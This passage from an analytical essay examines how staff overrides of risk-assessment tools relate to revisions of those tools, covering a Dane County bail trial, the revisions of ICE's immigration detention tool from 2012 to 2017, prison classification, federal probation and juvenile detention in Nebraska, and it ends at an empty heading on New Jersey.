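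In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose scores were near a cut-off between supervision levels. They used the random assignment of parole officers to separate the effect of an override from differences between the parolees. They found that raising the supervision level above the tool's recommendation reduced new arrests over three years, while lowering it had no significant effect.

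Assamidanov and Powell suggest that officers sometimes notice risks that the tool omits. The Georgia result could also mean that closer supervision reduces arrests for anyone who receives it. To show that the officers chose well, a study would need to compare the people they picked with similar parolees picked at random for the same extra supervision. Until then, the result is a better argument for supervising more people closely than for changing how the tool scores them.

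### Whether an ignored tool does nothing

A tool may still strongly influence staff who often override it. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, yet the release rate dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, staff investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have met the mandatory threshold, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent.

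The most direct test is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor bail tool, in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge received the tool's scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first bail hearings. In the first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour.

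Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from 1,891 cases to test whether the decisions improved. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 25 per cent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore reduced disagreement by less than a fifth.

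Randomisation avoids the selective labels problem because the two halves contain similar people. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, the judge sets cash bail for 250, and 150 of the other 750 go on to offend. With the tool, the judge sets bail for 260, and 140 of the other 740 offend. The number who would offend if released without bail is unknown, but it is the same in both halves, apart from chance. With the tool, 10 fewer of these people are released without bail, so 10 more must receive it. They account for all 10 extra bail decisions, so the number of people who receive bail needlessly does not change.

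In the real data, the tool made no significant difference to the judge's rate of mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge with the tool deciding alone. The trial never tested this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results, but the range showed that the tool would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. For violent crime, the judge did better than the tool even if a needless bail order counted only about a third as much as a missed offender. For missed hearings, the judge did clearly better only if needless bail counted at least 1.6 times as much as failing to identify someone who would miss a hearing.

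This need not contradict the finding that most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and the tool ranked defendants at the same release rate. The Dane County study compared the judge with the tool's actual recommendations, which depend on the local matrix. That matrix recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. Some of the tool's needless bail came from recommending bail so often, and a more lenient matrix could reduce it without any change to the items or points.

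The tools may also have differed in quality. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, found that the scores moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, release without bail fell from 58 to 45 per cent. But 28 per cent of defendants had new criminal activity when the judge saw the scores, and 27 per cent when the judge did not. Danser and colleagues think the most likely reasons for the lack of improvement are that the tool sorted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If so, neither overriding the tool nor strictly following it could have prevented much crime.

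The wider research has similar findings. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the evidence on courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

Rewriting a tool to win compliance gains little, because a tool influences decisions only where its recommendation differs from what staff would have done, and the rewrite removes those differences. A limited concession might still keep staff willing to use the tool in other cases. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers who cannot override may manipulate the answers or quietly supervise low-risk people more closely than the tool advises. That is a good reason to permit overrides, but agencies can do so without changing the score to match them.

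### Dissent that justifies an edit

If overrides reveal a legal or arithmetic error, administrators should correct it at once. They don't need outcome data to confirm an error such as a database returning zeros. They should fix the faulty input or rule without changing the cut-offs.

A claim that the tool omits a relevant fact needs more proof. Staff should be able to name the fact and record it consistently, and it should predict the outcome among people who have the same score. The agency can test this in its own records if staff release enough people with that fact. If staff detain nearly all of them, the agency needs to compare lenient and strict decision-makers or run a trial. The same test applies when staff think the tool gives too little weight to a fact it already includes.

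Staff may also accept the ranking but object to what the tool recommends for a given score. The Dane County judge imposed less bail than the matrix recommended, and judges in Virginia gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores supported. Neither example shows that a score predicts badly. Officials may still change the matrix, but they should defend the change as a choice about how much risk to accept or whom to treat more leniently, without changing how the tool assigns points.

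Overrides that stem from custom, fear or politics are no reason to change how a tool measures risk, however many there are. Disagreement needs particular care when staff favour detention and the tool does not, because the agency's records cannot show whether the staff were right. Most of the disagreement at ICE was of this kind. Its supervisors may have been right about some of the people they detained, but the override rate was not evidence that they were.

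## How the US immigration detention tool was rewritten, 2012 to 2017

ICE made three large changes to the RCA between its launch and the summer of 2017. In January 2014 it changed the points for offences and family ties, moved the cut-offs and edited the recommendation matrix. In February 2015 it rebuilt the flight score around the date a person entered the country, and it stopped the tool from recommending bond. In June 2017 it stopped the tool from recommending release. Supervisors were overriding the tool before each change, but the agency gave their overrides as a reason only for the 2014 change.

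Outsiders can follow these changes because Evans and Koulish, with other lawyers and academics, sued for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act. Through the settlement, they obtained training courses for officers, headquarters' messages to the field offices, and a spreadsheet of the points in successive versions of the tool.

### The rules at launch

The public safety score came mostly from criminal records. The charge that had brought the person to ICE's attention added 2, 4, 6 or 7 points depending on its severity, whether or not it had led to a conviction. The most serious of the person's other convictions added as many as 7 points, but fewer if it was old. A conviction of moderate severity, for example, added 4 points for the first five years and 1 point after fifteen. Further convictions, repeated violent charges, open warrants for violent crimes and past breaches of supervision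 added more points, and suspected gang membership added 7.

A special rule gave a charge of drink-driving or domestic violence 7 points, as many as intentional homicide, although the same rules classed both offences as low severity. If ICE then detained the person, the RCA calculated another score to choose the level of security, which counted the two offences only by their severity. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers knew the 7 points overstated the danger. The difference could also have a practical reason, since someone who is dangerous when driving drunk may not be dangerous in a dormitory.

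Officers collected most of the information for the flight score by interview. A removal order with no appeal pending added 5 points and having no stable address added 2, as signs that a person might disappear. Ties to the community lowered the score. Living with close family and having a lawyer each took off 1 point, and having a citizen spouse or child took off 2. A low rating required a total of −5 or less, so a person needed several such ties to get one.

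ICE later moved the cut-offs on both scales.

| Rating | 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety: low | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Public safety: medium | 5 to 11 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Public safety: high | 12 or more | 9 or more | 9 or more |
| Flight: low | −5 or less | −2 or less | 1 or less |
| Flight: medium | −4 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| Flight: high | 2 or more | 3 or more | 9 or more |

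The matrix turned each pair of ratings into one of the four outputs. The version below applied to people who had no final removal order, were not subject to mandatory detention, and had no special vulnerability recorded by the officer.

| Public safety | Flight | 2012 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
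| Low | High | Detain with bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| Medium | High | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Low | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |
| High | Medium | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
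| High | High | Detain with bond | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

When the output was detention with bond, the RCA also proposed a bond of $1,000 multiplied by the sum of the two scores. Someone with a single drink-driving charge (7 points) and a flight score of 2 would have received a proposed bond of $9,000. Headquarters told staff that the formula did not replace local practice, and some field offices set a standard bond of $25,000 in drink-driving cases.

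After the officer commented, the supervisor made the final decision from a screen that showed the two risk levels and the recommendation. The supervisor could open the answers behind them but did not have to.

Within a month of the national launch, the RCA was recommending detention without bond in 47 per cent of cases, detention with bond in 33 per cent and release in 0.8 per cent. It left the other 20 per cent to supervisors. Supervisors detained 76 per cent of people without bond and 15 per cent with bond, and released 10 per cent. They denied bond much more often than the tool recommended, but they also released more people.

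### Two causes of overrides in 2013

By February 2013 supervisors were overriding a quarter of the tool's recommendations. The largest cause was expedited removal, a procedure in which an immigration officer can order someone removed without a hearing, mostly at or near the border. The law requires ICE to detain people in this procedure, but the tool scored them like anyone else and listed them as eligible for bond. Supervisors therefore kept changing the recommendation to detention without bond.

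Drink-driving was the next largest cause of overrides. Supervisors overrode the tool in roughly 30 per cent of cases involving a drink-driving charge or conviction, again to refuse bond. The law did not require them to refuse it, but ICE told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that some field offices automatically detained people arrested for drink-driving. Supervisors in those offices would have to override the tool whenever it recommended bond for these people.

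By August 2013, ICE had reprogrammed the tool to detain people in expedited removal automatically. The overrides had shown that the tool clearly conflicted with the law, and the correction did not change how the tool measured risk.

ICE planned to check whether the drink-driving scores followed its current policy and to change them if they did not. Evans and Koulish point out that the agency could instead have asked the field offices to change their policies to match the tool. It could also have checked whether people with a drink-driving charge were more likely to abscond or commit another offence.

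The released rules also contain a legal error that overrides did not reveal. The tool treated the removal charge for violating a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not made detention mandatory for that charge. According to Evans and Koulish, thousands of people who were eligible for bond may have received a recommendation of detention without bond as a result. Supervisors seldom questioned such recommendations. An agency that looks for faults where staff disagree with a tool will tend to find those that make it too lenient for staff, rather than those that make it too harsh, as this one did.

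### The January 2014 revision

ICE headquarters announced the new scoring to its field offices in January 2014. It said the changes would bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by staff, and that it expected fewer overrides. The tool was to put more weight on criminal records, so that fewer people would rate as low risk to public safety, but it was also to recommend release more often for people with community ties and no criminal record.

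ICE raised the severity rating of domestic violence, prostitution, failure to register as a sex offender and possession of drugs other than marijuana from low to moderate. It raised several sexual offences involving children to high. It lowered petty theft, passing a bad cheque and illegal re-entry from moderate to low, and reduced the points for suspected gang membership from 7 to 5.

Moving the public safety cut-offs had a broader effect. Anyone with a score of 4 went from low to medium risk, and anyone with a score of 9, 10 or 11 went from medium to high. A single drink-driving charge still scored 7 and was still medium risk. A recent traffic conviction on top of that charge brought the total to 9, which was now high risk instead of medium.

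ICE made nearly everything on the flight scale more lenient. Living with close family took off 3 points instead of 1, as did six months at the same address. A citizen spouse or child took off 3 instead of 2. ICE did raise the points for past misconduct, such as breaching a bond or fleeing a removal order, from 1 to 2. Together with the new cut-offs, these changes gave many more people a low rating. Someone who had lived with close family at one address for six months, and had no other points, went from −2 to −6, and from medium to low risk of flight.

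ICE changed four boxes in the matrix. Two of the changes helped people at low risk to public safety. The tool now recommended release for those with a medium flight rating, and for those with a high rating it left the decision to the supervisor instead of recommending detention with bond. The tool no longer recommended bond for people at high risk to public safety if their flight rating was medium or high. ICE also relaxed one of its rules for people who had returned to the country after a removal. If they had a special vulnerability and were not at high risk to public safety, the tool now left the decision to the supervisor instead of recommending detention without bond.

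The more lenient changes had a visible effect in New York. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analyse records from the ICE field office that covers the city and the surrounding counties. Among people whom the law did not require ICE to detain, the tool recommended release for 61 of 5,159 (1.2 per cent) in 2013 and 292 of 3,920 (7.4 per cent) in 2014. Recommendations of detention with bond fell from 26 to 15 per cent, while those of detention without bond rose from 50 to 53 per cent.

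The 2014 revision therefore widened the gap between how the tool treated people with a criminal record and people without one, rather than simply making the tool harsher. Supervisors had been departing from the tool in the same way. The documents contain no sign that ICE asked whether the people who moved up a level were more dangerous. Evans and Koulish found that the changes were based on whom supervisors had detained, with no evidence that people the tool had rated low risk were committing crimes after release.

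### What the fall in overrides meant

The best figures on overrides in this period come from *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the Office of Inspector General at DHS, ICE's parent department. It covers all 228,095 decisions made with the RCA between 30 July 2012 and 31 December 2013.

| Output of the RCA | Detained without bond | Detained with bond | Released | Total |
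|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 119,674 |
| Detain with bond | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 64,892 |
| Release | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 1,558 |
| Supervisor decides | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | 41,971 |

Supervisors overrode 49,861 recommendations. The DHS Office of Inspector General gives the override rate as 21.9 per cent, but its denominator includes the 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation. Without those cases, the rate is 26.8 per cent.

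In the tool's first version, 86 per cent of these overrides changed detention with bond, which gives people the chance to pay for their release, to detention without bond. Supervisors made this change in two-thirds of the cases in which the tool recommended bond. Disputes over release were rare because the tool recommended release only 1,558 times in 17 months. Supervisors rejected a third of those recommendations (519).

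The override rate fell to 7.6 per cent from January to August 2014. The share of cases referred to supervisors without a recommendation also fell, from 18.4 to 15.7 per cent, so an increase in referrals does not explain the lower override rate. If the 7.6 per cent has the same denominator as the earlier figure, the override rate among cases with a recommendation was about 9 per cent, a third of what it had been.

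ICE credited both the August 2013 correction and the January 2014 revision for the fall in dissent, and the published figures do not separate their effects. The August correction dealt with expedited removal, which had been the largest source of overrides, and would have removed those overrides even if ICE had left every score alone. The 21.9 per cent is also an average over a period that includes the four months after the correction, and dissent was already falling during that period. The rate just before the January revision was probably lower, so the revision may have reduced dissent by much less than the drop from 21.9 to 7.6 per cent suggests.

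Despite the lower rate, the DHS Office of Inspector General judged the RCA slow and "not effective in determining which aliens to release". The full assessment had up to 178 fields, added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview and needed at least two levels of review. ICE replied that it measured the tool's accuracy, efficiency and effectiveness by how often field offices completed the assessment, how often the tool recommended each outcome and how often supervisors chose it, and how often supervisors overrode the tool. It added that some overrides were desirable because supervisors had to be able to use their discretion.

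The watchdog thought these measures showed whether officers were filling in the form and whether the recommendations matched "the decisions officers would already make". It had proposed others, including how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release and how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release. ICE objected that it had not designed the tool to predict judges' rulings or a detainee's ability to pay. That objection is fair for some of the proposals, but it does not address absconding, which a flight score is supposed to predict.

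ICE had planned its edits by comparing the tool's recommendations with the field offices' decisions for every category of crime and every flight factor. This resembles the way Maryland's tool, described earlier, had its points fitted to outcomes, except that the outcome here was the supervisor's decision. If supervisors overestimate the risk associated with a type of offence, a tool built this way will give that offence too many points.

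Evans and Koulish asked for the data that justified the choice of risk factors, their weights and the later changes, and received no documents of this kind. Such documents may still exist. According to their guide to the released files, ICE had to certify a complete search only for certain categories of record, and validation is not among those listed. The watchdog's report is firmer evidence, because it found that ICE headquarters did not evaluate how many people absconded after being recommended for release. Without that figure, nobody could have validated the flight score on those people.

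### The February 2015 revision

The next rewrite had a different stated purpose, which was to match new immigration enforcement priorities. President Obama announced them in November 2014 under the slogan "felons, not families". The priorities put recent arrivals among the people ICE should try hardest to remove, and ICE revised the RCA three months later.

Most of the changes were to the flight score. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and abusing a visa added 7. ICE dropped many of the older items, including some directly relevant to whether a person will disappear, such as having previously fled a removal order. It also removed the credit for having a lawyer or a work permit and reduced the credit for most family ties to 1 point.

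Evans and Koulish calculate that community ties could now take off at most 6 of the 14 points. A recent entrant with every possible tie would still have scored about 8, a medium rating. The new matrix gave the same output for medium and high flight ratings at every level of public safety risk, so family, home and property could no longer change the recommendation for people who had entered without authorisation since the start of 2014.

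The date of entry could have some value as a predictor, because a recent arrival may well have weaker ties than someone who has lived in the country for twenty years. But the score gave the date the same weight even when the officer had recorded strong ties. Evans and Koulish also cite court data showing that most newly arrived families attend their immigration hearings. ICE's staff guide listed each enforcement priority next to the recommendation that the new scores would usually produce, which suggests that the agency started from the recommendations it wanted and chose points to match.

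The public safety score changed less. ICE created a new lowest severity level, worth no points, for most traffic offences. Until then, two traffic offences within five years could put a person at medium risk. ICE also moved drug distribution and weapons offences into the group that scored 7 points, with drink-driving and domestic violence, and raised suspected gang membership to 9, enough on its own for a high rating.

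The matrix no longer recommended bond for anyone. Five of its nine boxes now led to detention without bond, up from two under the 2014 rules. Every version left the decision to the supervisor in three boxes, but not the same three. In 2015 the recommendation for people rated medium on both scales changed from referral to the supervisor to detention without bond.

Supervisors had been refusing bond against the tool's advice since 2012, so the new matrix suited their practice. But ICE does not give this as the reason in any document, and Koulish and Evans themselves attribute the 2014 revision to internal disagreement and the 2015 one to the enforcement priorities. This weakens the argument in *The Human Factor* that wider dissent gaps led to harsher rules. Its data span two rewrites, but only the 2014 one has a documented link to dissent, and that one was partly lenient.

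### One record under three sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows how the edits combined. ICE arrests a man in March 2017. He crossed the border without authorisation in January 2014, and a court convicted him of possessing cocaine in March 2014. He has no other criminal record. He has lived at the same address for more than a year with his wife and their small daughter, a US citizen by birth. He has a work permit and a valid identity document.

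This case assumes that ICE has not used the drug conviction as a ground for removing him. If it had, every version of the tool would have recommended detention without bond. The case also assumes that the officer records no special vulnerability and no drug use, although a single point for past drug use would not change any of the results. The 2012 and 2014 rules were out of date by March 2017, but applying them to the same facts isolates the effect of the rule changes.

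| Item | 2012 rules | January 2014 rules | February 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine conviction, three years old | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Public safety rating** | **2, low** | **4, medium** | **4, medium** |
| Lives with close family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at the address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Citizen child | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Work permit | −1 | −1 | Not scored |
| Valid identity document | −1 | −1 | 0 or −1 |
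| Entry after 1 January 2014 | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| **Flight rating** | **−6, low** | **−11, low** | **11 or 10, high** |
| **Output** | **Release** | **Supervisor decides** | **Detain without bond** |

The published rules leave it unclear whether an identity document still counted in 2015, but his flight rating is high either way.

He loses the recommendation of release between the 2012 and 2014 rules because of two edits. ICE raised the severity of drug possession, which took his score from 2 points to 4, and it lowered the cut-off for low risk so that 4 points no longer qualified. Either edit alone would have left him at low risk, so officials who tested them one at a time on his case would have seen no effect. The same revision improved his flight score by 5 points, but this did not help him because his flight rating was already low.

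The change also meant that a supervisor could detain him without overriding the tool and explaining why.

His public safety score is the same under the 2014 and 2015 rules, and the result differs only because of his entry date. If he had crossed the border a month earlier, in December 2013, his flight score under the 2015 rules would have been −3 or −4, and the supervisor would have decided his case.

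### The end of the release recommendation in 2017

After February 2015 the tool recommended release only for people with a low rating on both scales. In June 2017 ICE removed the release recommendation for them as well. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security's explanation that the change aligned the tool with President Trump's executive order on border security. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing migrants while their cases are pending.

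Koulish and Evans argue instead that officers "trained" the algorithm by overriding it. They cite the rise in overrides described earlier. In the New York records, the override rate for people at low risk to public safety reached almost 40 per cent the month before ICE changed the tool.

The order of events fits the department's explanation at least as well as it fits this account. The president signed the executive order on 25 January. *ICE Memo on Implementing the President's Border Security and Interior Immigration Enforcement* (2017), posted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, dates the agency's internal instructions to 21 February. In that memo ICE said its officers would "work to detain aliens pending a final determination" of whether to remove them. Overrides in New York also began to rise in February.

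A supervisor who overrode the tool to detain a low-risk person that spring was following the agency's instructions. The tool still contained the previous administration's policy, and staff could adopt the new one sooner than programmers could rewrite the rules. On this reading, the order caused both the overrides and the edit, and the agency would have edited the tool even if supervisors had kept accepting its recommendations.

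The overrides may still have hastened the edit, since each one required a written justification and a rate of 40 per cent meant a lot of extra work. But Koulish and Evans have data from only one field office, and the change was national. They also cite nothing like the 2014 message, in which headquarters said it wanted fewer overrides, so the executive order is the better-supported cause. The 2017 figures also show that a rising override rate may reflect managers' instructions rather than front-line staff's own objections to a tool.

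As reported, the tool could now recommend only detention, but it still referred some cases to supervisors. Among people in the New York records whom the law did not require ICE to detain, the tool recommended release for 148 in 2017 and none in 2018. In 2018 it recommended detention without bond for 87 per cent and referred the other 13 per cent to supervisors. Koulish and Evans suppose that low-risk people were either referred or recommended for bond. Referral is more likely, because their table shows no bond recommendations after 2015.

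Supervisors kept the power to release people. An agency spokesman said that staff could override the tool, according to a journalist's records request that ICE (2018) repeated in its reply. The edit had removed the need to justify detaining someone at low risk, but a supervisor who released someone despite a recommendation to detain them still had to explain why.

### The tool since 2017

ICE was still using the RCA in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but the inspector general's 2024 audit found no assessment for 33 per cent of the people in detention, according to HSToday. Nine of the 25 field offices completed fewer than three-quarters of their required assessments, while ten completed at least 90 per cent.

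The audit also covered the 11,754 people whom ICE released although the tool had recommended detention. Of these, 11,608 had a high flight rating and only 328 had a high public safety rating. If the 2015 points were still in force, many of the people released may have had a high flight rating simply because they had entered recently, which would make their release less worrying.

The auditors recommended a formal policy on when officers must run the assessment and how they must justify departing from it. That recommendation is now closed. ICE does not publish the scoring rules, and Evans and Koulish obtained them only up to October 2016, so it is unclear whether the tool used in 2025 and 2026 can recommend release again. It is also unclear whether the flight score still uses 1 January 2014 as the cutoff for recent arrivals. If that date has not changed, someone who crossed the border in the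 spring of 2014 and has lived in the country for more than twelve years still receives 14 points as a recent arrival.

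## Revisions in prisons, probation, juvenile detention and bail

ICE wanted fewer overrides when it revised its tool in 2014. Guidance for US prisons gives a normal range for the override rate and explains why a rate above or below that range is a concern.

### The normal range in prisons

Prisons score people on arrival, and again at least once a year, to decide how closely to guard them. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide for the US Justice Department's National Institute of Corrections, says staff should normally use their discretion to override the scores of 5 to 15 per cent of prisoners. About half of these overrides should raise the custody level and half lower it. The range excludes overrides that policy requires, such as when a rule bars from minimum security anyone with more than two years left to serve.

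The upper limit on overrides exists because prisons adopted scores so that two members of staff would place the same person at the same level, and frequent overrides undo that. The lower limit exists because no form covers everything relevant about a person. Staff who almost never override a score may have stopped using their judgement, which leaves some people at the wrong level.

Checking whether overrides split evenly between raising and lowering the level helps show whether they lean in one direction. If a score is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, staff corrections should include both increases and decreases. When nearly all overrides raise the level, either the tool is too lenient or the staff are too cautious.

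Hardyman and Austin report that agencies have reassessed and modified their systems because of problems such as high override rates, new sentencing laws, overcrowding and doubts about whether the scores work for women. They recommend a new validation every three to five years even without such problems, covering the risk factors, their weights, the cut-offs and the override rules. The agency must also test any new form on a sample of its own prisoners. Several staff members score the same 25 to 50 cases, and they should agree on the custody level at least 90 per cent of the time. An unusual override rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show which part of the tool to change.

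Prisons can validate a scoring tool without the selective labels problem that courts face, because staff can observe misconduct at every custody level. However, stricter custody may itself prevent some misconduct.

In February 2024, New Mexico's prisons held a far larger share of people than normal at a level different from the one they scored. The Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* gives figures for two classification forms. On the first, 447 of 688 people scored at Level I, the lowest level, but the prisons placed only 30 people there. On the second, 1,610 of 3,399 scored at Level I, but the prisons placed only 164 there. So at least 61 per cent of the first group and 43 per cent of the second were at a different level from the one they scored.

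Policy may have required many of these overrides, in which case the 15 per cent limit would not apply to them. But the department could bring its rate within the range without moving any prisoners, by changing the cut-offs so that hardly anyone scored at Level I.

### Overrides and violence in federal probation

Federal probation officers can override the Post Conviction Risk Assessment in two ways. They can use a policy override for people convicted of sex offences, people who are persistently violent or severely mentally ill, and young people with long criminal records. Any other override is discretionary, and the officer must write a full justification.

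The tool's scores run from 0 to 18. Scores up to 5 are low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) analysed 58,524 first assessments made between August 2012 and December 2013. Officers overrode 9.4 per cent of them, and 98 per cent of those overrides raised the risk level. Officers made an average of 3.1 contacts a month for low-risk people they moved to the highest level, compared with 1.1 for those they left at low risk.

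Officers recorded 3,121 of the overrides as discretionary, or 5.3 per cent of all assessments. The researchers sorted the written reasons and found that 45 per cent of these overrides fell under one of the four policy categories. Reclassifying them reduced the discretionary rate to 2.9 per cent. Under the prison standard, which does not apply to probation, 5.3 per cent would be within the normal range and 2.9 per cent would be below it.

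Sex offences accounted for 72 per cent of policy overrides. Federal policy recommends starting people convicted of these offences at the highest level while the officer assesses how dangerous they are, then lowering the level for those found not to be dangerous. Administrators could have made most of these overrides unnecessary by adding points for a sex offence to the score. Because they kept the rule separate, researchers could still compare each person's original level with later arrests. Cohen and colleagues did this and found that the overrides had made prediction less accurate.

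The general score is only loosely related to violence. Among people whose risk level officers did not change, 0.6 per cent of the low-risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a year, compared with 8.7 per cent of the high-risk group. More than nine in ten people at the highest level had no such arrest. An officer who knows only the general level cannot tell someone likely to commit an assault from someone likely to commit a theft.

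*This Issue in Brief*, which introduced a set of articles on violence in the September 2016 issue of the judiciary's journal, *Federal Probation*, explains that the wish to prevent serious harm had led to a search for better ways to predict it. Version 2.0 of the tool adds a violence rating to the general risk level, and the lowest category indicates a low probability of committing a violent crime. Federal officials later used this rating to reduce supervision. They recommended the lightest form for more people at low/moderate risk if they had 6 or 7 points, were in the lowest violence category and met several other conditions, such as having no sex offence conviction.

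The documented reason for adding the rating is public safety, not officers' overrides. The overrides would have been weak grounds for adding it, because officers cited persistent violence in only about 12 per cent of policy overrides. That was roughly 455 cases, or less than 1 per cent of the people assessed.

### Limits and audits in juvenile detention

Steinhart also uses a figure of 15 per cent in his guide to juvenile detention tools, but he applies it only to young people who score below the cut-off for detention. He says that detaining more than 15 per cent of them undermines the tool. In a 2005 field test in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, staff detained 73 of the 115 young people who scored below the cut-off, or 64 per cent. Staff also released three young people whom the tool would have detained. Dividing all 76 overrides by the 307 cases in the test gives a rate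 of only 25 per cent.

Steinhart's main controls are a list of specific reasons, a supervisor's signature and regular monitoring of which reasons staff choose. He would replace "danger to others" with a statement that the child threatens to harm someone if released. He would also have separate boxes for parents who cannot be found, cannot come immediately or refuse to come, so that the agency can see which problem to work on.

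The agency also has to define when detention begins. Some sites allow a grace period of four or six hours before they count a child as detained. Longer grace periods reduce the number of recorded overrides, so Steinhart advises against counting a night in a cell as a release.

Letting officers add or subtract points, as Santa Clara County does, also reduces overrides and could hide a lot of disagreement. In a 2003 test there, officers used these points on 132 of 293 forms, but moved only three young people above the cut-off for recommending detention and eight below it.

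Early tests, rather than staff overrides, prompted the best-documented edits in Steinhart's guide. Chicago and Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, raised their cut-offs for detention because the tests had not shown the fall in detention they wanted. These edits moved the tools away from existing practice, unlike ICE's changes, which brought its tool closer to what staff already did. If staff in such a county keep detaining the same children, raising the cut-off will increase the override rate. An agency that judges its tool by that rate would therefore have a reason not to raise the cut-off.

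Multnomah also changed one item on its form, which originally added 7 points on a 12-point scale for having "no known community ties". While monitoring the tool, county staff noticed that this particularly affected Latino youths, who were reluctant to reveal the addresses of undocumented parents. The county reduced the item to 3 points and continued to monitor its effect. The county's evidence was about who was being detained, and Steinhart does not report whether the item predicted missed hearings or new offences.

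A county can test how a revised form would change detention before adopting it. In 2004, staff in Pierce County, Washington, scored 200 new arrests on an old form and a draft. Under the old form, 99 of the young people would have been detained, compared with 55 under the draft. This kind of test cannot show how young people released under a new form would behave.

### Twelve years of overrides in Nebraska

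Nebraska last revised its juvenile detention tool in 2013, with help from the Casey Foundation. A score of 5 or less means release, and 12 or more means secure detention. Scores in between lead to supervised release or a less secure facility.

*Analysis of the Nebraska Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (Moore and Hobbs, 2015) found that probation officers overrode the tool in 45 per cent of 1,812 cases in the year from September 2013. Officers followed 93.5 per cent of the scores that called for secure detention, but only about half of the lower scores. Voices for Children, an advocacy group, points out that 578 of the 1,191 young people whom officers detained had scored for release. Officers gave "other" as the reason for about two-thirds of these detentions.

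*Nebraska Detention Risk Assessment Instrument (RAI) Validation Study* (Hamilton, Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,604 cases from July 2019 to June 2024. The tool was still in use, unrevised, at the time of the study. Officers had overridden 40 per cent of its recommendations, 33 per cent upwards and 7 per cent downwards. The override rate ranged from about 13 per cent in one probation district to 66 per cent in another.

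In focus groups, officers gave reasons for departing from the tool's recommendations that often had little to do with risk and that changing its point values would not address. Shelters had no beds, police would not drive a child home, or the parent was the victim of the alleged offence. Some judges expected officers to detain anyone with a warrant. The tool could also recommend a less secure facility that no longer existed in the area, so the officer had to choose something harsher or more lenient.

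Other complaints concerned the score. A violent felony adds 12 points, enough for secure detention, while any other felony adds 6. Officers disagreed about which charges were violent. One officer described two young people caught in the same stolen car whose officers scored the offence differently. Officers also wanted the tool to add points for firearms.

Hamilton and colleagues then tested how well the tool predicted outcomes over six months. Among 3,875 young people held for no more than 72 hours, the area under the curve was 0.43 for missed hearings and 0.47 for new offences, both slightly worse than chance. High scorers who were released quickly may have been safer than others with the same score, which would make the tool look worse than it was. But when the researchers included young people held for longer, and followed them from their release, both figures were still only 0.49.

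The researchers also fitted new points to three-quarters of the released group and tested them on the rest. The area under the curve rose to 0.63 for missed hearings and 0.67 for new offences. Their draft has a separate score for each outcome, and the points for the alleged offence differ greatly.

| Most serious alleged offence | Current points | Draft points for a new offence |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 12 | 25 |
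| Other felony | 6 | 25 |
| Violent misdemeanour | 4 | 25 |
| Other misdemeanour | 2 | 25 |

The two columns are on different scales, so only the differences within each column matter. Under the current tool, a violent felony counts six times as much as an ordinary misdemeanour. In the draft, the two charges count the same, because the seriousness of the charge did little to predict whether a young person would offend again. If an administrator had responded to the officers by adding points for serious charges, the tool would have relied more on a weak predictor of new offences. However, the outcome covers all new offences, and the charge might be more useful for predicting violent ones.

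Hamilton and colleagues present the draft as a demonstration and recommend that the state develop a new tool. Nebraska shows that frequent overrides do not necessarily lead an agency to revise its tool, even when the tool performs badly.

### New Jersey's new recommendations

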